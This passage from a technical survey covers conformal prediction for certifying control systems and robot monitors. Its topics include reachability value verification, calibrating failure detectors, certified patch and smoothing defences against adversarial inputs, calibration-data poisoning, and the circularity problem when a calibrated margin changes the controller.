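where s ranges over the five seconds after t, and r over the five seconds after s. The outer minimum stands for "whenever". The first term in the braces deals with moments at which the car is close enough to the centre already.

A run's true robustness is unknown until it ends, so the monitor forecasts the rest of the run and computes the robustness of the forecast. In the direct method, the score of a calibration run is its forecast robustness minus its actual robustness, which is positive when the forecast was too optimistic. Calibration gives a bound C on this score, and the monitor clears a run only if its forecast robustness is above C.

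With α = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that at most 5 percent of all runs will be cleared and then violate the requirement. The violation rate among cleared runs can be higher. If the monitor clears only one run in ten, up to half of the cleared runs could violate the requirement without contradicting the theorem.

The indirect method first calibrates a region around the forecast state at each future step, at level α/T, and then computes the lowest robustness that any path through these regions could have. With 200 steps and α = 0.05, it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs, whereas the direct method needs 19. Lindemann and colleagues had 5,680 F-16 runs, which was barely enough, because the threshold at each step was still the largest error in the set. In 100 test runs, every run that either method cleared did meet the requirement, though the indirect method gave lower robustness estimates.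 For the car, they had 200 calibration runs per controller and used only the direct method. The indirect method's one advantage is that it can show which part of a requirement is at risk, which a controller could use to change its plan.

### Learned reachability values

Temporal-logic robustness measures how a particular run turned out. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, instead measures how well a run could turn out from a given starting state. The basic quantity is again a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the smallest permitted distance. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the general form, in which the value of a state is

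min over disturbances, max over controls, min over time of the margin.

This value is a satisfaction score for the requirement that, whatever the disturbance does, some control keeps the margin at or above zero at every moment. The disturbance is an opponent in a game and may respond to the control. A state is safe if its value is at least zero.

Computing the value exactly on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, because the computation required grows exponentially with their number. Engineers therefore train neural networks to approximate the value, but a network may assign a positive value to a state from which the system will crash. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses simulated runs to correct for such errors. Its main example has three cars that move at constant speed and can only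 steer, which makes nine state variables. There is no disturbance, so the value is the largest minimum margin that any steering can achieve.

An earlier method by the same authors raises the safe level above zero until no sampled state above it leads to a crash under the learned controller. If the network is badly wrong about a single state, this discards many safe ones. The newer method allows some crashes. The engineer picks a level, simulates N random starting states above it, and counts the number k that crash. The probability that a new starting state above the level is safe then follows the beta distribution from Wilks's tolerance limits, with parameters N−k and k+1. Unlike ordinary calibration, which finds the threshold for a chosen coverage, this method fixes the threshold at a margin of zero and infers the coverage.

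In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated runs crashed, so the mean of the beta distribution is about 99.98 percent. Lin and Bansal increased the volume of states they could certify from 0.56 to 0.81 by lowering the guaranteed safety from 99.999 to 99.974 percent. If a network is too inaccurate for this, they retrain it on the margins measured in simulation. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, retraining increased the volume certifiable at 99.99 percent from zero to 0.19.

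*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the difference between a learned value and the safety a run achieves. This is much like the direct method for temporal logic, with the learned value as the forecast.

These guarantees hold for starting states drawn at random in the same way as the calibration states, but not for a starting state that an adversary picks. Lin and Bansal also left worst-case disturbances to future work. This is a serious gap because simulating random disturbances reveals little about the worst one. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) extends the guarantee to systems with disturbances. It also notes that the theorem certifies a single level chosen in advance, and uses multiple hypothesis testing when the engineer wants to choose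 among several levels.

### One bad step sets the score

One terrible step gives a run a terrible maximum, even if the other 49 steps are excellent. Longer runs have more chances to contain such a step, so they tend to score higher. The problem grows with the number of values per run, and a dose map has a very large number of voxels. Brodeur and colleagues tested how large this effect is with 100 head-and-neck cancer patients whose scans the network had not seen. They calibrated on 50 patients, tested on the other 50, and repeated this for 25 random splits, with a coverage target of 90 percent.

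They compared two scores for a patient, the largest error in any voxel of the body and the 0.9-quantile of the voxel errors, which ignores the worst tenth. The table gives the median width of the resulting dose intervals in grays, the unit of absorbed dose, for a network whose mean error was 2.5 grays. Doses range from 0 to 80 grays, so an interval 80 grays wide gives no information.

| Score | Calibration | Organs at risk | Tumour target | Rest of body |
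|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | One threshold | 56.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
| Maximum | One threshold per region | 36.5 | 24.8 | 43.9 |
| Maximum | One threshold, errors divided by estimated uncertainty | 80 | 50.4 | 69 |
| 0.9-quantile | One threshold | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| 0.9-quantile | One threshold per region | 15.4 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| 0.9-quantile | One threshold, errors divided by estimated uncertainty | 15.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 |

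All six versions had coverage close to 90 percent, as the theory predicts. The intervals based on the maximum are wide because a single outlier voxel determines a patient's score, and the resulting threshold applies to all the other voxels too.

The quantile gives a weaker guarantee than the maximum. The maximum guarantees that, for 90 percent of patients, every voxel's dose is within its interval. The quantile allows a tenth of the voxels to be outside, and they could all be in the same organ. Separate thresholds per region help only in part, because the study treats all the organs at risk as one region, and the voxels allowed outside in that region could still all be in a single organ. Each region also has its own 90 percent guarantee, and the chance that all three hold for the same patient may be lower. In a robot run of 50 queries, a 0.9-quantile would leave out the five worst, and any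 one of those could be enough to knock over a glass. An engineer whose requirement must hold at every step has to accept the maximum's larger threshold or change the requirement.

In the rows with estimated uncertainty, rescaling made the maximum worse, although dividing by a typical error helped in the forecasting examples. Cleaveland and colleagues use one fixed weight per time step, fitted to many runs, whereas Brodeur and colleagues divide by the disagreement among 16 networks about each voxel of each patient. If the networks predict nearly the same wrong dose in even one voxel, the divisor is close to zero and the patient's maximum score is very large. A few such voxels don't affect the quantile, so it benefits from the same rescaling.

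Learned reachability has the same weakness. *ConDR* (2026) notes that methods bounding a network's training error expand the unsafe region by the size of the worst violation, wherever it occurs. The paper instead trains the network to be conservative.

### Failure monitors calibrated on successful runs

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used whole-run scores to detect failures in two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. Their monitor contains a world model, a network trained only on normal runs to predict the next camera images and joint readings from the recent past. The score at each moment is the model's uncertainty about its own prediction. They smooth this score over a window of 50 samples, so that a brief spike counts for less, and take the maximum over the run. The threshold is a high quantile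 of these maxima on held-out normal runs, so calibration needs no examples of failure.

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) monitor vision-language-action models. Their detector reads the model's internal representation of each action and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. They train it on successful and failed runs, with one label per run, and calibrate it on successful runs alone. The threshold varies over time because even a successful run may score higher at some stages than at others. The false-alarm guarantee still covers the whole run, so the probability that a new successful run sets off an alarm at any point is at most α.

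Both monitors require the calibration runs and future good runs to be exchangeable. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot can break this assumption. They also average the thresholds from 32 random splits of their held-out runs, which makes the result depend less on any one split. But the rank argument applies only to a threshold from a single split, so averaging makes the bound on false alarms approximate.

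Neither calibration limits the number of failures that the monitor misses. Failed runs are not used to set the threshold, and they come from a different distribution, so the ranks of the successful runs give no information about them. For example, Ward and colleagues include a baseline score that is a random number at each moment. Calibrated at α = 0.05, it would give false alarms on about 5 percent of successful runs, as guaranteed, but would catch only about 5 percent of failures.

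Real detectors can perform about as poorly as guessing. Park and colleagues tested several on OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy that succeeded in 51 percent of its runs on a simulated benchmark. Four that relied on the probabilities the policy assigned to its own outputs had balanced accuracies between 0.49 and 0.52 on familiar tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration would give each of these detectors the same bound on false alarms as an accurate detector.

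The number of failures a monitor catches therefore has to be measured by experiment, and the result holds only for the kinds of failure tested. Ward and colleagues produced 2,048 failed runs of a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. To cause the failures, they coloured the block orange, coloured it green, reduced its friction or removed its friction. The world model's uncertainty was generally higher in these runs than in normal ones, but it might not be for another kind of failure.

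A test inside a controller can have the same one-sided guarantee. In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) adjust a safety controller's settings while it runs, and reject a proposed setting if several networks disagree too much about its effects. Conformal prediction limits how often this test rejects situations like those in the training data, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones.

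An engineer can bound missed failures by calibrating on failed runs instead and setting the threshold near the low end of their scores. Lindemann and colleagues mention earlier work that used conformal prediction to bound a monitor's false negatives. At α = 0.05, calibration requires at least 19 failed runs, which may be expensive to collect on a real robot, and future failures must be exchangeable with them. The two calibrations generally give different thresholds. If the threshold from failed runs is lower, no single threshold meets both targets, and the engineer must either find a better score or accept more errors of one kind.

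## Covering masks and attack-aware thresholds, 2020 to 2025

Calibration on clean runs doesn't guarantee coverage under attack, because an attacker breaks exchangeability. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked an ordinary conformal predictor for small photographs. Changes too slight for a person to notice reduced its coverage almost to zero.

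Some defences remove the attacker's pixels before the image reaches the model. Others compute how far an attack can raise the score and increase the threshold by that amount.

### Double masking

PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues presented in 2022, blanks out one part of the image after another to remove the attacker's pixels, and it always returns a label. An earlier defence, Minority Reports, also blanked out parts of the image, but when the labels disagreed it could only raise an alarm. An attacker could disable the classifier by triggering the alarm every time, a serious weakness in a driverless car with nobody to take the wheel.

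Its masks are called covering masks because at least one of them fully hides any permitted patch. Suppose the image shows a dog, and an attacker has added a patch that makes the classifier answer "cat". PatchCleanser then works as follows:

1. The classifier labels the image under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label.
2. If they disagree, PatchCleanser picks out the masks whose label differs from the most common one. It leaves each of these in place and adds every mask in the set on top, one at a time. If all the resulting images have the same label, it returns that label.
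3. If none of the dissenting masks passes this second round, it returns the most common label from the first.

The answer is provably right for any image with two-mask correctness, meaning that the classifier gives the clean image its true label under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. Under a mask that hides the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so its label is "dog". Step 1 therefore cannot return "cat", because it requires all the labels to agree. Step 2 cannot return "cat" either, because the second masks always include the one that hides the patch, which makes the label "dog". Step 3 could return "cat" only if "cat" were the most common label. In that case, the mask that hides the patch would be a dissenter and every second mask added to it would give "dog", so step 2 would already have returned "dog".

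Trying every mask position would be slow, since a mask 24 pixels wide fits into a 224-pixel image in about 40,000 places. PatchCleanser moves the mask in larger jumps and makes it bigger than the patch to compensate. Let P be the side of the patch, M the side of the mask, and s the stride, the distance between neighbouring mask positions. Along one axis, the first mask hides pixels 0 to M − 1, and the second starts at pixel s. A patch that sticks out beyond the first mask reaches at least pixel M, so it starts at pixel M − P + 1 or later. The second mask catches it if s is no larger than M − P + 1, which gives the covering condition

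P ≤ M − s + 1.

For example, a patch 32 pixels wide takes up about 2 percent of a 224-pixel image. A mask of 64 pixels with a stride of 33 just meets the condition. It needs six positions along each axis, so there are 36 masks, each hiding 8 percent of the image. The first round takes 36 queries, and checking two-mask correctness takes 666. With three positions per axis there are only nine masks, but each must be 96 pixels wide. Each then hides 18 percent of the image, and the classifier makes more mistakes.

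On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 percent of clean test images correctly. It was certifiably correct on 62.1 percent against a square patch covering 2 percent of the pixels anywhere in the image. The best earlier certified defences reached about 55 percent on clean images, because they used networks in which each feature depends on only a small region of the image. In 2025, *PatchDEMUX*, which adapts double masking to images with several labels, still ranked PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for single labels.

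The 62.1 percent figure refers to labelled test images. Checking two-mask correctness requires the true label and the clean image, and a deployed classifier has neither. PatchCleanser therefore cannot determine whether a particular new photograph is certified.

### When the answer is a movement

An image classifier can still output "dog" when a mask hides the dog's tail, but a robot's movements shift slightly under every mask. Double masking therefore fails at every step when applied to movements. No two masks produce the same movement in the first round, so there is no most common answer, and no mask passes the second round.

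Rounding movements to the nearest centimetre doesn't solve this, because 1.49 and 1.51 cm still round to different numbers. A tolerance does, but it makes the proof harder. Two labels that equal a third also equal each other, but with a tolerance of 1 cm, movements of 0 and 2 cm both agree with a movement of 1 cm and not with each other. A proof for movements therefore has to track which answers the test compared, as Lu and colleagues do for their robot certificate.

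### Smoothing a policy

Randomised smoothing makes no attempt to locate the attack. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and uses the average or the most common answer. Two inputs that are close together look much alike once they are noisy, so the smoothed answer changes only slowly as the input moves. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and some outcome has probability p on the clean input. On any input within distance r, its probability is at least

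Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the input values. The bound holds for any model, however it works inside.

For a controller, the outcome can describe the whole episode. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, set out the procedure for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards. The defender runs many episodes with noise on every observation and records the total reward, or return, of each. Suppose at least 90 percent of noisy episodes have a return of 100 or more, after allowing for sampling error. If the attacker's budget for the whole episode is 0.5σ, at least Φ(1.28 − 0.5), or 78 percent, of episodes still reach 100 under attack. With a budget of 2σ, the guarantee drops to 24 percent. Adding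 up such bounds over all levels of return gives a lower bound on the average return.

The attacker may adapt each change to what has happened so far in the episode, which the one-input bound doesn't allow for. In 2021, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that the worst such attacker uses the entire budget on a single number at the first step. That case reduces to the one-input bound, so the bound also holds for adaptive attackers.

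Wang and colleagues point out that the certified return falls quickly towards zero as the attacker's budget grows, and that the noise makes the agent perform worse even without an attack. Their training method, CAMP, achieves up to twice the certified return of earlier methods, but it applies only to agents with discrete actions.

Smoothing certificates showed either that an action would not change or that the return would stay above some level. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue for certifying safety instead, because return mixes safety with efficiency, and during a rare attack people care far more about whether a car crashes than whether it arrives on time. Their method splits the policy in two. One part estimates the true state, such as the positions of obstacles, from the camera image, and the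 other acts on that estimate. At each step, they compute all the actions an attack of a given size could cause and simulate every resulting branch. They then certify the largest attack size at which no branch reaches an unsafe state. This requires a simulator of the environment, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends the smoothing-based bounds on return to a risk-averse measure, which penalises variability in returns as well as a low average. In the experiments, risk-averse training generally raised the certified bound, especially against large attacks, but too much risk aversion made the policies overly cautious and lowered the bound again. The certificate still concerns return, so a policy with a high certified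 value can occasionally crash.

Smoothing is also poorly suited to patches. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of these by 1 moves the image a distance of √3072, or about 55. The image experiments described below allow for distances of 0.125 or 0.25. Noise strong enough to cover a distance of 55 would hide the picture.

### Leaving room in the threshold

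Smoothing can also keep conformal coverage intact under attack. Let S be the score a run would have without an attack and S′ its score with one. Suppose no permitted attack can raise a score by more than Δ, so that S′ ≤ S + Δ. The engineer calibrates a threshold q on clean runs as usual, then uses q + Δ instead. If S ≤ q, then S′ ≤ q + Δ. The first inequality holds with probability at least 1 − α, so the second does too.

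Suppose the 95th smallest of 99 calibration scores is 1.8 and an attack can add at most 0.4 to a score, so the new threshold is 2.2. A run that would have scored 1.7 without the attack scores at most 2.1 under it and passes. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the threshold and designs the attack around it, because the rank argument applies only to the clean score, which the attacker cannot affect.

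The higher threshold also applies to clean runs. If three of the calibration scores are between 1.8 and 2.2, about 98 percent of clean runs pass instead of 95, and the certificate weakens from agreement within 1.8 to agreement within 2.2. Raising the threshold makes sense when the right answer has to stay below it, as with prediction sets and error margins. For a failure monitor it would be a mistake, because it would guarantee that at least 95 percent of attacked runs set off no alarm.

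For an episode score, Δ has to hold for the whole run. If an attack adds at most 0.4 at every query and changes nothing else, the maximum also rises by at most 0.4. But an attack at the third query moves the arm, so the fourth query starts from a different place, and Δ must allow for that too. (A change to the controller itself also shifts the scores, and control engineers have since used the same inflation for that.)

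Asaf Gendler and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in 2022, under the name randomly smoothed conformal prediction. A label's score is, for example, one minus the probability that the classifier gives it, and the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. A neural network's score can jump after a tiny change to the image, so without smoothing Δ could be as large as the score's whole range. Gendler and colleagues therefore average the score over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and apply Φ⁻¹ to the result. An attack at distance ε can change this smoothed score by at most ε/σ, which serves as Δ. With ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, Δ is 0.5. Applying Φ⁻¹ to an average score of 0.8 gives 0.84, and adding 0.5 gives 1.34, which corresponds to an average score of 0.91.

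### The missing sampling error

Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found a gap in this guarantee. The proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute. A program estimates this average from a few hundred noisy copies, so the result is slightly off, and the original method had no bound on the error.

Bounding the error separately for every calibration image doesn't work well. With 10,000 calibration images and 99.9 percent confidence for each, the chance that all the bounds hold is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005. The repair by Yan and colleagues, RSCP+, treats the sampled average itself as the score. If the program draws the noise in the same way for every image, the sampled averages are exchangeable, and the rank argument applies to them directly. Only the new image then needs error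 bounds, one for its clean version and one for its attacked version. By Hoeffding's inequality, each error is at most

b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

with probability at least 1 − β, where N is the number of noisy copies. To pay for the two chances of error, the threshold is calibrated at a coverage of 1 − α + 2β.

With N = 256 and β = 0.001, the settings in their main experiments, b is 0.116. In the example above, the first correction for sampling error raises the clean threshold from 0.8 to 0.916, the allowance for the attack raises it to 0.970, and the second correction for sampling error raises it to 1.086. Since no score can exceed 1, the prediction set contains every label. With 4,096 copies, b is 0.029 and the final threshold is 0.956, which excludes some labels again.

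The same thing happened on real images. With a 90 percent coverage target, the repaired method returned every possible label on all three image collections, which made coverage perfect but the predictions useless.

Yan and colleagues made the prediction sets smaller by reshaping the score so that few scores lie just above the threshold. Raising the threshold then adds few labels to the sets. Using 500 separate images, they replaced each score with its rank and then applied a steep S-shaped function, which pushes scores below the 90th percentile towards 0 and scores above it towards 1. This preserves the order of the scores, so ordinary conformal prediction would return the same sets with or without the change. The table gives the average number of labels per set.

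| Image collection | Labels available | Attack distance | Original score | Reshaped score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.125 | 10 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.125 | 100 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.1 |

The best result for CIFAR-100 also required retraining the classifier while simulating the raised threshold. For ImageNet, the best result required a tighter bound on the sampling error than Hoeffding's. Increasing the number of noisy copies per image from 256 to 4,096 also reduced the average set for CIFAR-10 from 2.29 labels to 1.82, but took sixteen times the computation.

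*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses neural network verification instead of sampling. Verification derives bounds on a network's output from its weights, so the defender needs access to them. The paper's experiments used an attack distance of only 0.02, and at that distance Zargarbashi and Bojchevski obtained prediction sets half the size with smoothing.

### From thousands of noisy copies to one

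Δ can differ from image to image. A defender can bound the effect of an attack separately for each calibration image and set the threshold from those bounds, or keep the threshold unchanged and bound the clean score of each new image from its attacked version. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) calls these calibration-time and test-time robustness. Individual bounds can be tighter than a common one, but they take more computation. CAS, the leading method of 2024, computed at least one bound per calibration image and needed about 2,000 noisy copies of each image to keep its prediction sets small. On ImageNet, with that many copies and a 90 percent coverage target, it still returned all 1,000 labels.

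With Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, the defender calculates only one bound, because it doesn't depend on the image or the label. BinCP records only whether each noisy copy's score passes a cut-off. Calibration picks the cut-off so that, for the required share of calibration images, at least 60 percent of the noisy copies pass. By the smoothing bound, an attack at distance 0.125 with σ = 0.25 can reduce a pass rate of 60 percent to no less than Φ(0.25 − 0.5), or 40 percent. The defender therefore accepts any label for which at least 40 percent of the noisy copies pass.

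Sampling error still needs a correction. The defender must bound the pass rate of every calibration image and of every possible label for the new image, so 250 calibration images and 1,000 labels require 1,250 bounds. But the data are now counts of passes and failures, which allow much tighter bounds than averages of arbitrary scores do. On CIFAR-10, about 150 noisy copies were enough to produce small prediction sets, while earlier methods had used 2,000 to 10,000. For attacks measured by the sum of absolute changes, a variant computes the pass rates exactly and needs no correction.

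Even 150 model calls for each decision would be slow on a robot. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* reduces the number to one. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, generalise the idea, which is to apply the smoothing bound to the miscoverage level instead of to the score. The defender adds noise once to each calibration input and once to the new one, and calibrates on the noisy scores. If an attack at distance σ/2 must not raise miscoverage above 5 percent, the defender calibrates at

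Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.5) ≈ 0.016.

An attack can raise the failure rate from 1.6 percent to at most 5 percent. This bound holds for each input and, because it is concave in the failure rate, also for the average over inputs. A finite threshold now requires at least 62 calibration examples instead of 19, and the guarantee holds on average over both the noise and the data.

### Poisoned calibration data

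An attacker who can tamper with the calibration recordings does not need a patch. With 99 episodes and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the attacker gives four recordings enormous scores, the threshold can rise only to the largest genuine score. If the attacker does this to five recordings, the fake scores fill the top five places and the threshold is the lowest of them, so the attacker controls it completely. The robot's certificate would then guarantee agreement only within a uselessly wide tolerance. Lowering scores does less damage. If the attacker replaces the five highest scores with very low ones, the threshold becomes the 90th smallest genuine score, and average coverage drops from 95 to 90 percent.

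If an attacker can change each calibration score by at most Δ, the value at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most Δ, so raising the threshold by Δ restores the coverage. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, consider a stronger attacker, who can add, delete, arbitrarily change or relabel a limited number of examples in both the training and calibration data.

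Scholten and Günnemann's defence limits the influence of any one example. It sorts the training images into separate groups by a fixed rule, such as the sum of each image's pixel values, and trains a classifier on each group. A label's score depends on how many classifiers vote for it. The defence divides the calibration images in the same way, calibrates a threshold on each group, and keeps a label only if enough of the resulting prediction sets contain it. Adding or deleting an example affects only one group, so a few such changes cannot overturn a clear majority. They call a prediction set reliable if the attacker can neither remove a label from it nor add one.

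With five calibration groups and a coverage target of 90 percent, a label must be in at least four of the five prediction sets to enter the majority set. This requirement comes from the binomial distribution, which assumes that the five sets cover the true label independently. But all five sets are computed for the same new image, and an unusual image is likely to make several of them miss the true label at once. The majority set can therefore have less than 90 percent coverage on clean data, although Scholten and Günnemann state that it keeps the 90 percent guarantee. For example, suppose the scores are independent and continuous, and each group has nine calibration images, the minimum for a finite threshold. Each set then has 90 percent coverage, but the chance that at least four of the five contain the true label is only about 87 percent. The shortfall shrinks as the groups grow, and coverage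 on clean images was maintained in their experiments.

### What each approach promises

If an image has two-mask correctness, double masking guarantees that no permitted patch can change its label, regardless of why the attacker chose that image. A raised threshold instead protects a proportion of runs. At α = 0.05, up to one clean run in twenty scores above the original threshold, and the method gives no guarantee for those runs. An attacker who can recognise them and attacks only those could succeed every time, while overall coverage stayed at 95 percent.

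Zargarbashi and colleagues give up a guarantee for individual images in return for speed. They replace a slow smoothing certificate with a quick test, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold, and calibrate the test so that at most 5 percent of inputs are both approved and mislabelled because of an attack. On ImageNet, with an attack distance of 0.14, the smoothing certificate needed 1,950 model calls per image and certified 70 percent of images, while the quick test needed one call and approved 56 percent. Because the 5 percent limit applies to all inputs, up to 9 percent of approved images could be mislabelled because of an attack. Running the smoothing certificate on the images that the quick test rejected raised the approved share to 72 percent, with an average of 779 calls per image.

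*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) takes another approach, for software that detects intruders on computer networks. It computes the score only from features that the attacker cannot change, so Δ is zero and coverage is the same with and without an attack. A mask that hides the patch has this effect on an image, but the defender doesn't know which mask that is. Under the other masks, the patch is still partly visible and may push a robot's answer anywhere within the robot's range of movement. A score that compares answers across masks therefore has no useful Δ, and raising the threshold cannot guarantee that an attacked run will pass.

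## Thresholds that change the controller, 2025 to June 2026

Scores can shift even without an attacker. When a controller uses the calibrated threshold as an error margin, the threshold changes how the machine moves, which changes the scores. The deployed controller may then produce runs unlike those used for calibration.

### Conformal robustness

Many controllers rely on a model that predicts how a machine's state x, such as its position and speed, will change under an input u. The true rate of change, f(x, u), is not known exactly, and the model estimates it as f̂(x, u). In *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) calibrate a bound q on the difference between the two and build it into the controller, a method they call conformal robustness. A run's score is the largest model error during the run, and q is the usual conformal quantile of these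 scores.

For safety, the margin enters through a control barrier function h(x), a number that is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. It could be the safety margin around an obstacle, as in reachability. The controller may choose only inputs for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the obstacle, h is large and the machine may approach quickly. As h falls towards zero, so does the permitted speed of approach. It follows that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−γt), so a run that starts safe stays safe.

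A control Lyapunov function V(x) serves the same purpose for stability. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The constraint dV/dt ≤ −cV makes V shrink at least exponentially, which brings the machine to the target.

The controller can predict dh/dt only from the model. Let ∇h be the gradient of h, the vector of rates at which h changes with each component of the state. The prediction is ∇h · f̂(x, u), and if the model error is at most q, the prediction is wrong by at most ‖∇h‖q. The controller therefore demands that much extra:

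∇h · f̂(x, u) + γh ≥ ‖∇h‖q.

At every moment, a barrier controller picks the permitted input closest to the one it would otherwise have used. Tightening the constraint by a margin that depends on q makes the true system satisfy the original constraint whenever the model error stays within q. The Lyapunov version of the tightened constraint is ∇V · f̂(x, u) + cV ≤ −‖∇V‖q.

Hsu and Tsukamoto tested this in simulation on four standard problems, with models learned from data.

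| System | Requirement | α | Margin q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Approach the upright position at a set rate for 5 seconds | 0.1 | 0.196 |
| Cruise control | Stay at least one second behind the car in front for 5 seconds | 0.05 | 0.102 |
| Car with constant speed | Steer around a circular obstacle for 10 seconds | 0.1 | 0.554 |
| Pole on a cart | Approach the upright position at a set rate for 5 seconds | 0.05 | 0.144 |

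In each case, the controller with the margin met the requirement and a similar controller without it did not. But the samples were small. The pendulum and the cruise control had 30 test runs each, and even 30 runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent.

The last two systems use a barrier or Lyapunov function learned by a neural network, and such a function may violate the constraint slightly at some states. Hsu and Tsukamoto therefore propose a second calibration, in which the engineer records new runs with the finished controller and calibrates a bound v on the largest violation. The lower bound on h then drops by up to v/γ, so a run that starts near the edge of the safe set may go slightly outside it. The miscoverage levels of the two calibrations also add up.

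### The circular dependence

The guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume exchangeability directly and allow the runs to come from different controllers. But an engineer has to record the calibration runs before q is known, so those runs use a controller that doesn't contain q, while the new run uses one that does. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe this dependence as circular, since the margin depends on the runs, the runs on the controller, and the controller on the margin. Fixing the controller in advance would restore exchangeability, but then the engineer couldn't use the margin to design it.

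The assumption that the calibration runs and the future run come from the same closed-loop process is still common. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* makes it. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), on power grids, acknowledges that its calibration runs used no margin, while the deployed controller uses one.

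An acceptance threshold avoids the problem as long as the controller reacts to the test only after a failure. Until the first failure, the run is the same as it would have been without the test, so the same runs pass. An error margin can alter every action from the start, so it does not have this guarantee.

### A controller that is unsafe on every run

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show how badly this can go with a system that has a single state variable x, which must stay at or above zero. The model is dx/dt = u, but the true system is

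dx/dt = −(1 + x)u.

In the safe region, the model has the direction of the control backwards, so it predicts that a positive input raises x when the input actually lowers it.

The calibration runs start at random between x = 0 and x = 1 and use the constant input u = −u₀, with u₀ positive. Under this input x always rises, so every calibration run is safe. The size of the model error is (2 + x)u₀, which is largest at the end of the run. For runs of length T, the exact 1−α quantile of the scores is

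r = u₀(1 + (2 − α)e^(u₀T)).

With u₀ = 0.3, T = 2 and α = 0.1, the margin r is about 1.34.

The engineer then puts this margin into a barrier constraint with h = x and γ = 0.5. The constraint becomes u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34, and the permitted input closest to −0.3 is u = 1.34 − 0.5x. At x = 0, the controller applies an input of 1.34 to raise x, but x falls at a rate of 1.34, so the model error is 2.68, twice the margin. At x = 1, the input is 0.84 and the error is 2.52. Every run leaves the safe set within 1.2 time units, and no run has a score within the margin.

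More data would not help, since r is already the exact quantile. A smaller α would raise r and so increase the error at x = 0, which is always 2r. With no margin, the controller would have been safe, because its input would never have been positive and x would never have fallen.

Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest weighted conformal prediction for cases where exchangeability fails. This method weights each calibration run and reduces the guaranteed coverage by a penalty that depends on how much the old and new distributions differ. It doesn't help here, because the calibration scores all lie between 0.84 and 1.40 and the deployed scores are all above 2.5. Since the distributions don't overlap, the penalty is at its maximum, and any weights that give a finite threshold leave a guaranteed coverage of zero.

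The example shows that the conformal guarantee can, in theory, fail completely even when the calibration is perfect and every calibration run was safe. The example is extreme, and an engineer would probably notice a model that predicts motion in the wrong direction.

### Updating the margin in rounds

The repair by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues approaches the right margin gradually, in rounds:

1. Record fresh runs with the current controller, whose margin is r, and compute the threshold q from their scores. This uses the Hoeffding correction, so q has the desired coverage with confidence 1−δ.
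2. Find a number κ such that changing the margin from r to r′ changes the score of a run by at most κ|r′ − r|, if the run starts from the same state.
3. Choose the smallest new margin for which r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.
4. Deploy the controller with margin r′, and start again from step 1.

Step 3 inflates the threshold in the same way that conformal prediction does to protect against attackers, but here it protects against the controller update. The comparison in step 2 makes sense because the system is deterministic, so the starting state and the controller determine the entire run. A bound that holds for each starting state also applies to future runs, because their starting states come from the same distribution as before.

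The new margin appears on both sides of the inequality in step 3. If κ is less than 1, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) when q is below r, and

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) when q is at or above r.

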